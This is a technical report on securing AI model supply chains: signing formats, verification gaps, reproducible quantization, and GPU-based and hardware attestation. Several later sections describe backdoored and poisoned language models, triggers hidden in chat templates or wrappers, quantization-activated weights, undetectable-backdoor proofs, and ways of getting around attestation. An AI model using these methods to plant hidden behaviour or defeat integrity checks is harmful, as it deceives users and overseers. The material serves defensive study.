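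The signer can also leave files out of the manifest. The software skips files belonging to the version-control program Git by default, and an example in the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* library leaves out the README. The signature records what the signer left out so that the recipient's software can skip it too. Anyone could then rewrite that README, where developers often describe a model's limits, and the folder would still pass verification.

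In the third change, the files are untouched but the recipient expects the wrong signer. To verify a Sigstore signature, the recipient must enter the expected account name and the login provider that authenticates it. Users of IBM's Granite models, for example, enter an IBM email address and the address of IBM's login service. If either differs from what the signer used, verification fails before the software compares any files.

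Accepting an impostor's model is more dangerous than rejecting a genuine one. If an impostor signs altered weights under their own account, and the recipient copies the expected name from the impostor's web page, verification succeeds. The software cannot prevent this because it cannot determine whose model the recipient wanted. Its documentation says there are "no sensible defaults" for verification.

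Version 1.0 of the command-line tool checked signatures correctly but misreported failures. When verification failed, it also printed that verification had passed and returned the exit code for success. An automated system that relied on this code would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the fault.

### Comparing the key options

OMS works with several kinds of key, because its designers wanted companies to be able to keep the signing systems they already had.

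| Option | What a thief would need | How the owner could notice misuse | How recipients can reject a bad signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A copy of the key file | Someone finds a model the owner did not sign | Stop accepting the public key |
| Company certificate | A copy of the key file | Someone finds a model the owner did not sign | Stop accepting the certificate, once they learn of the theft |
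| HSM | The device, or access to a computer or login that can request signatures | The device's signing records, if someone reads them | Stop accepting the public key or certificate |
| Sigstore keyless signing | Control of the signer's account or automated workflow | An unexpected entry in the public log | Block the particular model, or stop accepting the identity |

A bare key has no certificate, so it has no name or expiry date attached and no certificate authority can revoke it. Recipients must get the public key from a source they trust. The signature file can contain a copy of the key, but that copy doesn't prove who owns it, because an impostor could include their own.

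A company certificate adds a name and a chain of trust, but recipients still need a reliable copy of the certificate at the top of that chain. NVIDIA tells its customers to download the model, the signature and the certificate from its own online catalogue. That protects them against a damaged download or a dishonest mirror site. It offers less protection against an intruder who takes over the catalogue and might be able to replace all three. A customer who saved the certificate earlier, or got it from another source, would be safer.

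Version 1.1.0 added support for signing with an HSM. The device makes the key harder to copy, but the signature is verified with an ordinary public key, so verification does not show whether an HSM was used. Recipients have to trust the publisher's claim or ask for separate evidence of the kind that CAs must collect for code-signing keys.

### Sigstore's keyless signing

Sigstore is the project's default and recommended option. It is called "keyless", although the software briefly uses a signing key that the signer doesn't have to store. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated job presents an identity token from the platform it runs on. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that names the account or job. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the certificate as lasting just long enough to sign one model.

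The software signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log. It also puts proof of the log entry in the signature file. The recipient's software checks the proof and the name in the certificate. It also checks that the time of signing fell within the certificate's short life, a test set out in Sigstore's *Spec* for client software. The signature therefore remains valid for years after the certificate expires.

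A thief would gain little by copying a key that will soon be useless, so they would instead target the account or workflow, as the TanStack attacker did. The certificate then names the real owner of that account or workflow.

Unlike with the other options, the theft leaves a public trace, but this helps only if the owner checks for it. Sigstore's *Security model* makes users responsible for watching the log for certificates issued in their names, because Fulcio does not. Sigstore is developing a monitor to do this. A developer who signs a few models a year could review the entries by hand. One whose automated jobs sign thousands of checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, would need software that can distinguish expected entries from unexpected ones.

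Some of the project's own descriptions overstate what the log does. An insider with access to the signing workflow can still pass off a model as an official release, though not secretly if the company reads the log. *Taming the Wild West of ML* nevertheless presents the log as a way to stop a dishonest employee from doing this. Someone could also sign two different models under one identity. Each would have a valid log entry, and a recipient who checked only their own copy would notice nothing wrong. Yet Google wrote, in a post announcing the first stable version, that the log guarantees every user the same model.

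### Timestamps and revocation

According to Red Hat's description of the format, only keyless signatures come with a log entry and a timestamp. With the other options, the signature file contains only the public key or the certificate chain. If the company's key is stolen, recipients have to either reject everything signed with it or accept the thief's models along with the company's, as with the files without timestamps in the worked example on revocation dates.

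The company can recover more easily than a software publisher could, because the signature is in a separate file. It can sign the manifests of its genuine models with a new key, and nobody has to download the weights again. Customers would still need to learn that the old key should no longer be trusted, and neither NVIDIA's verification instructions nor the guide to version 1.1.1 includes a step for checking whether a certificate has been revoked.

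Keyless signing mostly avoids the need to revoke certificates, since each one expires almost immediately. But a bad signature made before the certificate expires stays in the log permanently and continues to verify. *Don't Panic*, Sigstore's guide to compromised accounts, rejects the "myth" that Sigstore's design makes revocation harder, and points out that recipients can refuse particular files. The log helps them decide which files to refuse, because it shows what was signed from the account and when. Each recipient's software still has to get the list of refused files from somewhere.

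The same problem can arise without a theft. Suppose a developer discovers a serious fault in version 2 of a model, withdraws it and releases version 3. Version 2 is still what the developer signed, so every old copy still passes verification. The developer could revoke the certificate, but that might also invalidate versions 1 and 3. No signature file can solve this by itself, because people who downloaded version 2 have a signature made before the withdrawal.

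They need a current list of withdrawn models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, describes how signing software can combine all the hashes in a manifest into a single root hash that identifies the whole model. A developer could publish the root hashes of withdrawn versions. This list would make it possible to reject version 2 specifically, but like Microsoft's list of dangerous drivers, it would do little against a thief with the signing key.

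Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a stricter system for ordinary software. *Revoke signatures generated by Signer* explains that a customer can revoke a single signature, after which the code package fails signature checks in AWS's Lambda service. Amazon can enforce this because it runs both the signing service and the computers that check the signatures. An AI developer that serves its own models could do the same, but someone who has downloaded the weights to their own computer has to set up the check themselves.

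### Claims about more than the files

A signature can cover statements about a model as well as its files. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claims: that a model has particular hashes, that it came from a particular process and inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. Version 1 of OMS covers only hashes. The project wants to add the other two, so that a company could, for example, automatically reject any model without a signed test result above some threshold.

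A signed test score identifies who reported the score. The recipient still has to trust that the signer chose a suitable test and ran it properly. Under CoSAI's approach, recipients decide whom to trust, and trust a signer less after catching a false claim. This gives honest companies a reason to sign, but it works slowly if false claims are hard to detect, as they often are with AI models.

Adding these claims also conflicts with the strict check on unlisted files. If a testing company puts its signed report in the model's folder after the developer has signed the model, the developer's signature fails verification because of the extra file. *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025) proposed leaving such reports out of the manifest by default. In April 2026 the project put the proposal on hold until it had a more general rule for exclusions.

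In a July 2026 interview on an OpenSSF podcast, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the project, discussed another option, which was to put all the claims in one file with a line for each. Someone could then delete a line without invalidating the signatures on the remaining claims, and a recipient might never learn that an unfavourable test result had been there. The project is still working on a format for version 2.

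### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used a company certificate to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, which marks them with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows the badge on a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature on that copy shows that NVIDIA published the files. To confirm that they are Meta's original weights, a recipient has to trust NVIDIA or look for a signature from Meta.

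IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore. IBM's *Signature verification* still calls this feature experimental and warns that future changes may break it. That caution has some basis in the project's history, because some early adopters had used a test format in their products before version 1.0 adopted a different one. The developers then had to support the old signatures, including their bugs.

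On Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, developers don't have to sign models themselves. The upload software signs each model automatically under the uploader's Kaggle identity, and the site checks the signature and displays the result. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) described this as a prototype, and Maruseac described it in 2026 as working. The case study suggests that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a fake account. They still have to know which account is Meta's. Because the model is signed at upload, the signature gives no evidence about what happened to the files before then.

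Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, offers an older and narrower kind of signature. Its *Signing commits with GPG* explains how users can sign each change they make to a model's folder, using the encryption program GPG, to prove that they made it. The website then marks the change with a "verified" badge. In an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, the company confirmed that it did not publish users' public keys, so someone checking a change on their own computer could get a different result from the website and would have to rely on the badge. Developers can also choose to include an OMS signature file in the folder.

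### Who checks the signatures

The common tools for running models do not check these signatures by default. Maruseac said that PyTorch and JAX, the main software libraries for building and running models, might verify them in the future. He also asked volunteers to add verification to tools such as Ollama, which downloads a model the first time someone uses it. Ollama users may never see the model's folder, so they are unlikely to verify it by hand.

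Even with NIM, NVIDIA's own software for running models, customers have to check signatures themselves. NIM automatically compares the downloaded files with a list of checksums, which are hashes used to detect damage. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes a separate procedure for checking the signature, in which the customer finds out which version of the model NIM chose, downloads the model, its signature and the certificate, and then runs the verification tool. The checksums catch a faulty download, but they offer less protection against an intruder who can change both the files and the list.

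Companies that run models on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers, can make the check compulsory. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that verifies a model before the program using it starts, and blocks the program if the check fails. The add-on skips any program that nobody labelled for checking before it started. It was at an early test stage when Sigstore announced it. Red Hat's packaged version of the signing tool was only a technology preview in April 2026, according to PyPI (2026).

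CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it into memory, since someone could alter the files after an earlier check. Maruseac considers it reasonable to verify once after download if a company then keeps the model in storage that nobody can change. This avoids rehashing terabytes at every start, but the company then relies on the storage system instead of the signature to protect against later changes.

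### Google's claim that users can trust a signed model

Google's 2025 post made a strong claim for this approach. It asked developers to sign models during training, and everyone to verify them whenever they upload, deploy or train further on them. If the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised", Google wrote, this "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". The conclusion needs at least seven premises:

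1. Nobody has compromised the computers and software that train the model.
2. The developer signs the model before anyone has a chance to alter it.
3. Every recipient verifies the signature before every use.
4. Only the developer can sign under the developer's identity.
5. The recipient knows which identity to expect.
6. The signature covers everything that affects how the model behaves.
7. The training data is sound and the developer means no harm.

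Google states only the first three. Its condition that nobody has compromised the training computers is hard to meet. Maruseac mentions cases in which interns sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting a checkpoint from which training later restarted. Signing each checkpoint and verifying it before a restart would catch some of this sabotage, but not sabotage by someone whose changes go through the normal signing process. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, the attackers slipped malware into the company's build, and the company signed it through its ordinary process. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of a leaked signing key, but it is a better example of a compromised production system.

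Current signing practice does not cover the period between training and release. NVIDIA signs just before publication, and Kaggle signs at upload. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model during this period, and a signature made at release would then cover the altered version. It recommends signing both at the end of training and at release, which would let an investigator compare the two signatures. However, some legitimate steps between training and release also change the weights, so different signatures would not always mean tampering.

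Having to verify the signature before every use is also a problem, as long as the usual tools do not do it automatically. People other than the owner can sometimes sign under the owner's name, as they have with stolen keys and hijacked workflows. The signature also covers only the files in the manifest, so it does not cover a compressed copy that someone else makes from a signed model.

The most serious gap is poisoned training data. Suppose someone plants pages on the web that teach a model to behave badly when given a certain phrase. A developer with perfectly secure computers could collect those pages, train on them and sign the result. The signature would be valid, because recipients would have exactly the model the developer made. Google listed data poisoning near the top of the same post. Reading "trustworthy" infrastructure to include clean data would mean assuming much of what users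 wanted to know, which they have no way to check.

The project also plans to sign datasets. The signatures would help an investigator find every model trained on a bad dataset and would reveal changes made after signing, but they would not show that the data was clean when it was signed.

Google's post also makes the narrower and much more defensible claim that users can verify that the model in an application is exactly the one the developers created. This claim doesn't depend on sound data or a well-meaning developer, only on the other premises. Where those hold, a recipient can rule out tampering by the sharing site, the network or anyone else who handled the files. This is useful because recipients cannot find such tampering by reading the weights, and ordinary testing may miss a hidden behaviour that appears only on particular inputs.

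## Studies of models that changed outside the signature

Google's narrower claim, that a signature lets users verify they have exactly the model the developers created, holds only for people who run the files the developers signed. Many people run other files, most often compressed copies made by third parties.

Developers usually release each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB. A quantized copy stores most weights in eight bits or fewer. At four bits each, the same model needs about 3.5 GB plus some overhead, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Many of these copies use the GGUF format, which the free programs llama.cpp and Ollama can run. Quantizing a model rewrites its weights, so the developer's signature on the original cannot cover the quantized copy.

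### How many copies outsiders could rebuild

An outsider could check a quantized copy by repeating the compression on the original weights and comparing the two files. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) measured how many publishers disclose enough to allow this check. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, dropped two that had no weights file, and examined one file from each of the remaining 198, which came from 61 publishers.

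To pass, a repository had to disclose four things:

- the full-precision weights;
- the version of the compression software;
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one (it records which weights matter most when the model runs on sample text);
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the compression software.

Liu and Tsai call the share that pass the Independent Verifiability Rate. It was 0 out of 198.

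A result of zero was likely because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could pass on its own metadata. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for each model. They found 19 that named the llama.cpp release but none that gave the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting. More repositories had public source weights and any calibration file they needed, 148 by a generous count and 111 by a stricter one. The survey is good evidence that publishers disclose too little for this kind of check. Liu and Tsai did not look for tampering, so the survey does not show how many of the 198 files had been tampered with.

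### Two missing settings

Compression software divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block and stores every weight as a small whole number. If a block has the weights 0.12, 0.31 and 0.575, then with a scale of 0.10 the software stores 1, 3 and 6, which the model later reads as 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. With a scale of 0.11, it stores 1, 3 and 5, which the model reads as 0.11, 0.33 and 0.55. The squared errors add up to 0.001125 in both cases, so a tiny rounding difference can decide which scale the software picks.

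Such differences do occur between computers. For example, a machine that keeps two significant digits can get two answers to 3.4 × 3.4 + 0.9, depending on when it rounds. If it rounds after each step, it gets 12, then 12.9, which rounds to 13. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 12.46, which rounds to 12. Compilers choose between these methods, and the default differed between the two computers Liu and Tsai used, one with an ARM processor and one with an x86 processor. When they compressed the same weights on both computers, the results differed for three of the four formats they tried.

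Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight published files, two from each of four repositories. All four repositories belonged to one publisher, who had disclosed more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, they could rebuild the weights in just one file. They then added two settings that the cards left out: the compiler's rounding method and the recipe for how strongly to compress each part of the model. With these, they rebuilt the weights in seven of the eight files bit for bit on the x86 computer, and in five on the ARM computer. The eighth file came from an older release of the software, and none of the six builds they tried reproduced it.

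So these files are reproducible in principle, and publishers could make most new ones checkable by recording a few more details and publishing the exact calibration file. When Liu and Tsai recalculated a calibration file from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was about five parts in 100,000, but it changed 141 of the 335 parts of the compressed model.

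The seven matches are strong evidence that those files are faithful to the publisher's own full-precision copy. That copy is a conversion of the developer's release, and Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion for only one model. Their result matched the publisher's copy exactly, but they could not rebuild that model's compressed file, so they never rebuilt any file all the way from the developer's original. They also tested only four repositories, all from an unusually open publisher, so we can't tell from their results what share of the 198 would pass the same test.

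A single compiler setting would remove much of the difficulty. With it, both computers produced identical files in all four formats. The one model tested for quality got 0.06% worse at predicting text, which is within the margin of error. As of September 2026, the llama.cpp project had not adopted a proposal to make the setting the default.

### Why not just sign the compressed copy?

Whoever compresses a model can sign the compressed copy, and the signature shows who released that file. But a dishonest publisher could alter the weights during compression and still produce a valid signature. The developer's signature can't be used to detect the change, because it covers the original file and neither signature links the two files. Somebody has to repeat the compression to show that the copy is faithful to the original.

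Liu and Tsai propose that publishers sign a list of everything that went into the compressed copy, including the hash of the original weights. Independent rebuilders would repeat the compression and post signed results in a transparency log, much as rebuilders do for ordinary software. Repeating the compression is far more practical than repeating a model's training. Liu and Tsai compressed models of up to 14 billion weights on a desktop-class Apple machine and a workstation.

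Checking a random sample of the file would be cheaper, but it works badly against small changes. If a file has N blocks, of which someone has altered m, and a verifier checks k blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If someone altered 100 of them, the verifier would need to check about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file, for a 95% chance of noticing. If someone altered only one, the verifier would need to check 95% of the file.

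Another shortcut would be to accept a rebuilt file that almost matches the published one. Liu and Tsai tested this with statistics that separate harmless rounding differences from random tampering. They could reliably detect tampering once it affected 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights, depending on how much the verifier knew about the publisher's computer. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, about two million random changes could go unnoticed. Targeted changes were much harder to detect. One made the model answer that the opposite of hot is "hot", and none of the statistics detected it. The same approach worked on two of the three prompts they tried, so even a verifier with good statistics needs an exact match.

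An exact match does not rule out an attack in which full-precision weights behave normally until someone compresses them. Liu and Tsai cite earlier researchers who prepared such weights. Every honest rebuilder would produce the same harmful compressed copy and report a match. Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a small model and did not get it to work, but they still treat the threat as real and undetectable by rebuilding.

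### Templates and wrappers

Users can get altered answers even when the model's weights are intact. An application usually has a wrapper program that reads configuration files, prepares the prompt and formats the model's reply. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed only the wrapper and configuration in applications built on 15 different models. The altered wrapper added text, such as a banner, to the model's reply only if the configuration file contained matching values. Splitting the condition between two files made it harder to spot by inspecting either one alone.

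Before any defence was applied, the added text appeared in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This is expected, because the wrapper is ordinary code that runs after the model has finished. Testing 15 models therefore adds less evidence than it seems to.

In another test, a signature covered the weights but not the wrapper or the configuration, and the added text still appeared in 73% to 82% of cases. It is odd that the figure fell, since a signature has no effect on files it does not cover. The paper attributes such shortfalls to differences in formatting and filtering, which doesn't explain why signing other files would lower the figure. These percentages are not good evidence that partial signing gives partial protection against this attack.

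Arif and colleagues say that signing the whole release, including the wrapper and configuration, and verifying it when the model runs prevents their attack "by construction". By default, the OMS software would catch the change if the wrapper were in the model's folder. But developers often copy a wrapper from a demonstration app or example notebook that the model's maker may never have seen.

Such a change can be hard to notice. In the experiment, accuracy on tasks with a definite right answer moved by less than two percentage points, so a company that tested the altered application on standard benchmarks would probably see nothing wrong. The researchers also uploaded a demonstration to Hugging Face and GitHub without setting off an automated security warning. They used an obvious banner for ethical reasons. One subtler payload, meant to reorder recommendations, took effect in only 17% of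 cases, largely because few replies contained a list to reorder. The researchers did not look for altered wrappers in real use. They say that publishers of open models rarely sign whole releases, but they give no count.

GGUF files raise a related problem because they contain a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Liu and Tsai cite two 2026 studies in which researchers planted hidden behaviour in the template without changing the weights. A signature on the whole GGUF file would reveal a change made to the template after signing, but Liu and Tsai's seven successful rebuilds would not, because they compared only the weights.

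### Checking large models quickly

Hashing a large model takes time, which gives companies a reason to sign or verify less than they should. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a model with 1.6 billion weights, saved as a file of about 8.6 GB, took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU. At that rate, two terabytes of weights would take about an hour and 40 minutes.

The Sentry system hashes a model's weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. A standard hash function works through a file in order, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of them at once. It then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash is left.

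The fastest version of Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU. The largest gain was with the SHA-3 hash function on the 1.6-billion-weight model. With SHA-256, which most current tools use, it was at most about 52 times as fast, on a data-centre GPU. The gain was smaller because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. This version of Sentry needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory for the largest model.

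These comparisons probably overstate what a company would gain from Sentry. Gan and Ghodsi compared it with software that hashes a model sequentially, even though their test machine's CPU had 64 cores. The OMS software can already hash pieces of a model in parallel, which would narrow the gap. Their largest model was tiny by current standards and fitted on one GPU, so the tests don't show how Sentry would perform on a model spread across dozens of GPUs.

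Sentry can also sign models, but it copies the signing key into GPU memory to do this, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the key in a hardware security module (HSM). A publisher could avoid this by using the GPU only to calculate the hash and having the HSM sign it. The risk is smaller with Sigstore's short-lived keys.

### When the check happens

The speed matters mainly because it allows a later check, which can catch more.

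| When the check happens | Tampering it can catch | Tampering it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| After download | Changes on the sharing site or network | Later changes on the company's disks |
| When the CPU reads the files | Those, and changes on disk | Changes on the way to the GPU |
| Once the weights are in GPU memory | Those, and changes on the way to the GPU | Changes while the model is running |

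Sentry checks the weights after they are loaded into GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine doing the check is secure, so their design does not protect against an intruder who controls that machine and can make the software report that the check passed.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, describe a similar system from Intel Labs. They say it cuts the time to verify a typical 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. That is plausible, because the weights would take about three seconds to reach the GPU at the connection speed they give, 32 GB a second. But their claim is a round figure for a typical model, and is less informative than Gan and Ghodsi's timings for named models.

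Spoczynski and Melara say that checking a model and running it on the same chip removes the gap between the two steps. Their example PyTorch code still has this gap because it reads the file from disk once to hash it and again to load the model, so it would miss a change made between the two reads. They also plan to have the hardware prove that the check took place, but this depends on Intel features that were not yet available.

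### Weights that were poisoned before signing

None of these checks helps if the weights were already harmful when the developer signed them, as in the earlier example of poisoned web pages. The usual worry is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The only protection is to find the backdoor in the model itself.

Some recent results are encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger for a model's backdoor without knowing the hidden behaviour in advance. When the backdoor always produced the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code. The models ranged from 270 million to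 14 billion weights.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. If a model-sharing site scanned 10,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, the scanner would find about nine of the ten, but with a 1% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 100 clean models. The tests also used backdoors that researchers had planted. The scanner looks mainly for fixed triggers, and may miss a backdoor that depends on context or that an attacker has trained to ignore inputs that only resemble its trigger.

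Other methods give investigators only a lead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one such method on models with known backdoors. In one model, the trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of prompts about deployment first, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour. In another, the trigger used lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play in archaic language. A person could follow up these clues, but an automated check that tested only for the bad behaviour itself would have passed both models.

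Recognising a trigger when it appears is easier than finding it beforehand. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models that switched from English to French or German after certain sequences of words. The researchers could tell prompts with the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly by looking at the models' internal activity (the numbers a model computes while processing text). They had planted the triggers themselves and knew what to compare, so the result does not show that anyone could find an unknown trigger in a downloaded model. The behaviour was also harmless and simple, and the models had only one billion and eight billion weights.

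However, monitoring may not require knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports on simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure of how reliably they rank a triggered case above an ordinary one, and some were trained on general examples unrelated to the trigger. These tests also used models that researchers had built to misbehave. Such a detector works while the model is running, so it could stop a bad answer but could not certify the weights before someone signs them.

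### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that scanning for backdoors has a theoretical limit. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by giving the model inputs and looking at its outputs. The backdoored model's outputs differ from the original's on some inputs, but finding one of those inputs would take too much computing power, as would finding a collision in a good hash function.

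*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, with backdoors that no test can detect, however much computing power it has. If a tester is equally likely to receive an honestly made model or a backdoored one, the best possible test is right with probability (1 + d)/2, where d measures how much the two kinds of model differ statistically, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. When d is almost zero, the best test is hardly better than tossing a coin.

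These proofs rule out a general scanner that could clear any model from any source. They concern models that their makers constructed in a particular way, and backdoors that let someone change a model's output by slightly altering the input. They do not show that a backdoor put into a large language model through poisoned web pages would be undetectable, and the Microsoft scanner's results suggest that many such backdoors can be detected.

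*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) brings the theory closer to practice. Its researchers planted backdoors in the weights of modern image-recognition models. They tested defences that examine or modify the weights and found them ineffective. They proved that the backdoor is undetectable only for an idealised version, and say a full proof remains open. They expect the approach to extend to language models but have not tested it there.

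A developer who suspects a backdoor may be able to weaken it without finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, but that a specialised form of training worked better on the models tested. The specialised training changes the weights, so the developer has to sign the result as a new model and withdraw the poisoned one.

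## Hardware attestation and the theft of attestation keys

An intruder who controls a machine can make it report that a model's files passed every check. Hardware attestation is meant to provide evidence the intruder cannot fake, because a chip signs it with a key that even the machine's operator should be unable to read.

Attestation evidence is worthless if somebody extracts the key from the chip. Since 2025, researchers have extracted keys from Intel processors with cheap equipment, and they have extracted the secret used to derive AMD's keys from one generation of processors with software alone.

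### A confidential machine with a GPU

Cloud companies divide each server into virtual machines, simulated computers that they rent to different customers. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Confidential virtual machines are now the usual form of trusted execution environment (TEE) for AI, because existing software can run in them unchanged. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX.

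Large models run mainly on GPUs. NVIDIA has offered a confidential computing mode since its H100 chip, but a GPU cannot provide this protection alone. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the confidential virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the code and data before sending them to it. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine therefore defeats the GPU's protection too.

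When both parts work, they protect the weights for as long as the model runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this protection on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which also encrypt the links between GPUs. That encryption matters for any model too large for a single GPU. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time because their system did not support the protected mode on several at once.

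### Attestation step by step

The steps below are for an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, the combination Gu and colleagues tested. The AMD steps follow *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a technical guide from the company Confidential.ai. The verifier is whoever wants to check the machine.

1. As the virtual machine starts, a separate security processor inside the AMD chip hashes what it loads: the start-up firmware, the core of the operating system with its initial files and settings, and the processor's starting state. The final hash is the launch measurement.
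2. The virtual machine asks the security processor for an attestation report and supplies 64 bytes to include in it. These might be a random number that the verifier has just chosen, which shows that the report is new, or the hash of a public key for an encrypted connection.
3. The security processor signs the report with a key that is unique to that chip and its firmware version.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's certificate, that certificate with AMD's intermediate key for the processor family, and the intermediate with AMD's root key. It also looks for the chip's certificate on AMD's revocation list.
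5. The verifier compares the launch measurement, firmware version, settings and 64 bytes with the values it expects.
6. A program inside the virtual machine checks the GPU, which signs its own report. The GPU derives its signing key from a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip, mixed with hashes of the GPU's firmware. Five certificates link this key to NVIDIA's root, and the program asks NVIDIA's online service whether it has revoked any of them.
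7. The program compares the 64 hashes in the GPU's report with NVIDIA's signed lists of approved values. If they all match, the user can put the GPU into service.

A toy version shows how the first step combines many hashes into one. Suppose the machine loads three pieces of software with hashes 6, 14 and 7. For each piece, the chip multiplies the running total by 5, adds the new hash and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. The total goes from 0 to 6, then 11, then 29. Swapping the first two pieces gives 14, then 10, then 24. The real calculation uses a proper hash function and also includes each piece's address in memory, so the measurement changes if anyone alters, moves or reorders the software.

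### What the verifier must already know

The verifier needs its own copies of the AMD and NVIDIA root certificates. If it downloaded AMD's root at every check, someone who controlled the network could send a fake one. For the same reason, NVIDIA's program replaces the root certificate from the GPU's driver with a local copy.

The verifier also needs the correct launch measurement. The software's owner can calculate this in advance, but only if every component can be reproduced byte for byte, and many builds can't be. Alternatively, the owner can sign the expected measurement, and the verifier can accept any software that the owner's key approves. The verifier then doesn't have to track every version, but there is another signing key to protect.

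Finally, the verifier has to decide which firmware is too old to accept and insist that debugging is off. For its GPUs, NVIDIA decides which firmware is acceptable and publishes hashes of the firmware it approves. Outsiders can do little to question that judgement because most of the software is secret. Gu and colleagues had to work out much of the design from patents and by intercepting messages. They found that the protected mode hid nearly all the GPU's control registers from the host but left 1,042 values readable, and they could not determine what most of these were for.

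### What a valid report shows

If nobody has stolen a key or found a way around the hardware, valid reports from both chips show that

- genuine AMD and NVIDIA chips produced them;
- the chips were running particular firmware versions;
- the virtual machine started with particular software;
- the virtual machine supplied the 64 bytes in AMD's report.

They do not show that

- the software is free of bugs or backdoors;
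- nobody has broken into the virtual machine since it started;
- the virtual machine loaded the right weights;
- the model behaves well;
- the machine is in a secure building.

AMD's launch measurement covers only what loads at the start, so it normally omits a model's weights, which a program reads from disk afterwards. The developer can close this gap by building the weights' expected hash, or the public key for their signature, into the measured software and having that software refuse any weights that fail the check. Anyone verifying the attestation report can then confirm that the loaded software includes this check.

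An attestation report can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine. Including the hash of a connection key in the report is meant to prevent this. However, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection and found that none stopped an attacker from relaying the report. In such an attack, the user would verify a legitimate server but send encrypted data to a malicious one. The problem affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

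### Attesting how a model was made

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes using hardware attestation to verify a model's history as well as the machine running it. A confidential virtual machine carries out a task such as training, fine-tuning, compressing or testing a model. It hashes all inputs and outputs and adds the GPU's own report, and an Intel processor signs the result. A regulator or customer can check the result later, without seeing the data or the weights, by comparing the hashes with reference values from an authority they trust.

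Training data makes this difficult. A large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, and training programs read its records from ordinary disks in random order. The virtual machine has to hash each record as it arrives, but a hash that depends on the order would be different every time. The researchers therefore use a hash for which order makes no difference. With the toy numbers above, adding 6, 14 and 7 gives 27 in any order. (Plain addition is as insecure here as it was in the toy signature, so the real method is more elaborate.)

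The system added less than 11% overhead to common operations on an Intel server with an H100. It would fill two gaps in model signing. First, a signed test score is only as reliable as the organisation that ran the test. Attestation shows that a known test program produced the score from that model. Second, attestation would let people verify that a compressed copy came from the developer's original without repeating the compression. Attested training is less helpful against poisoned data, because it only identifies the dataset, which somebody still has to examine.

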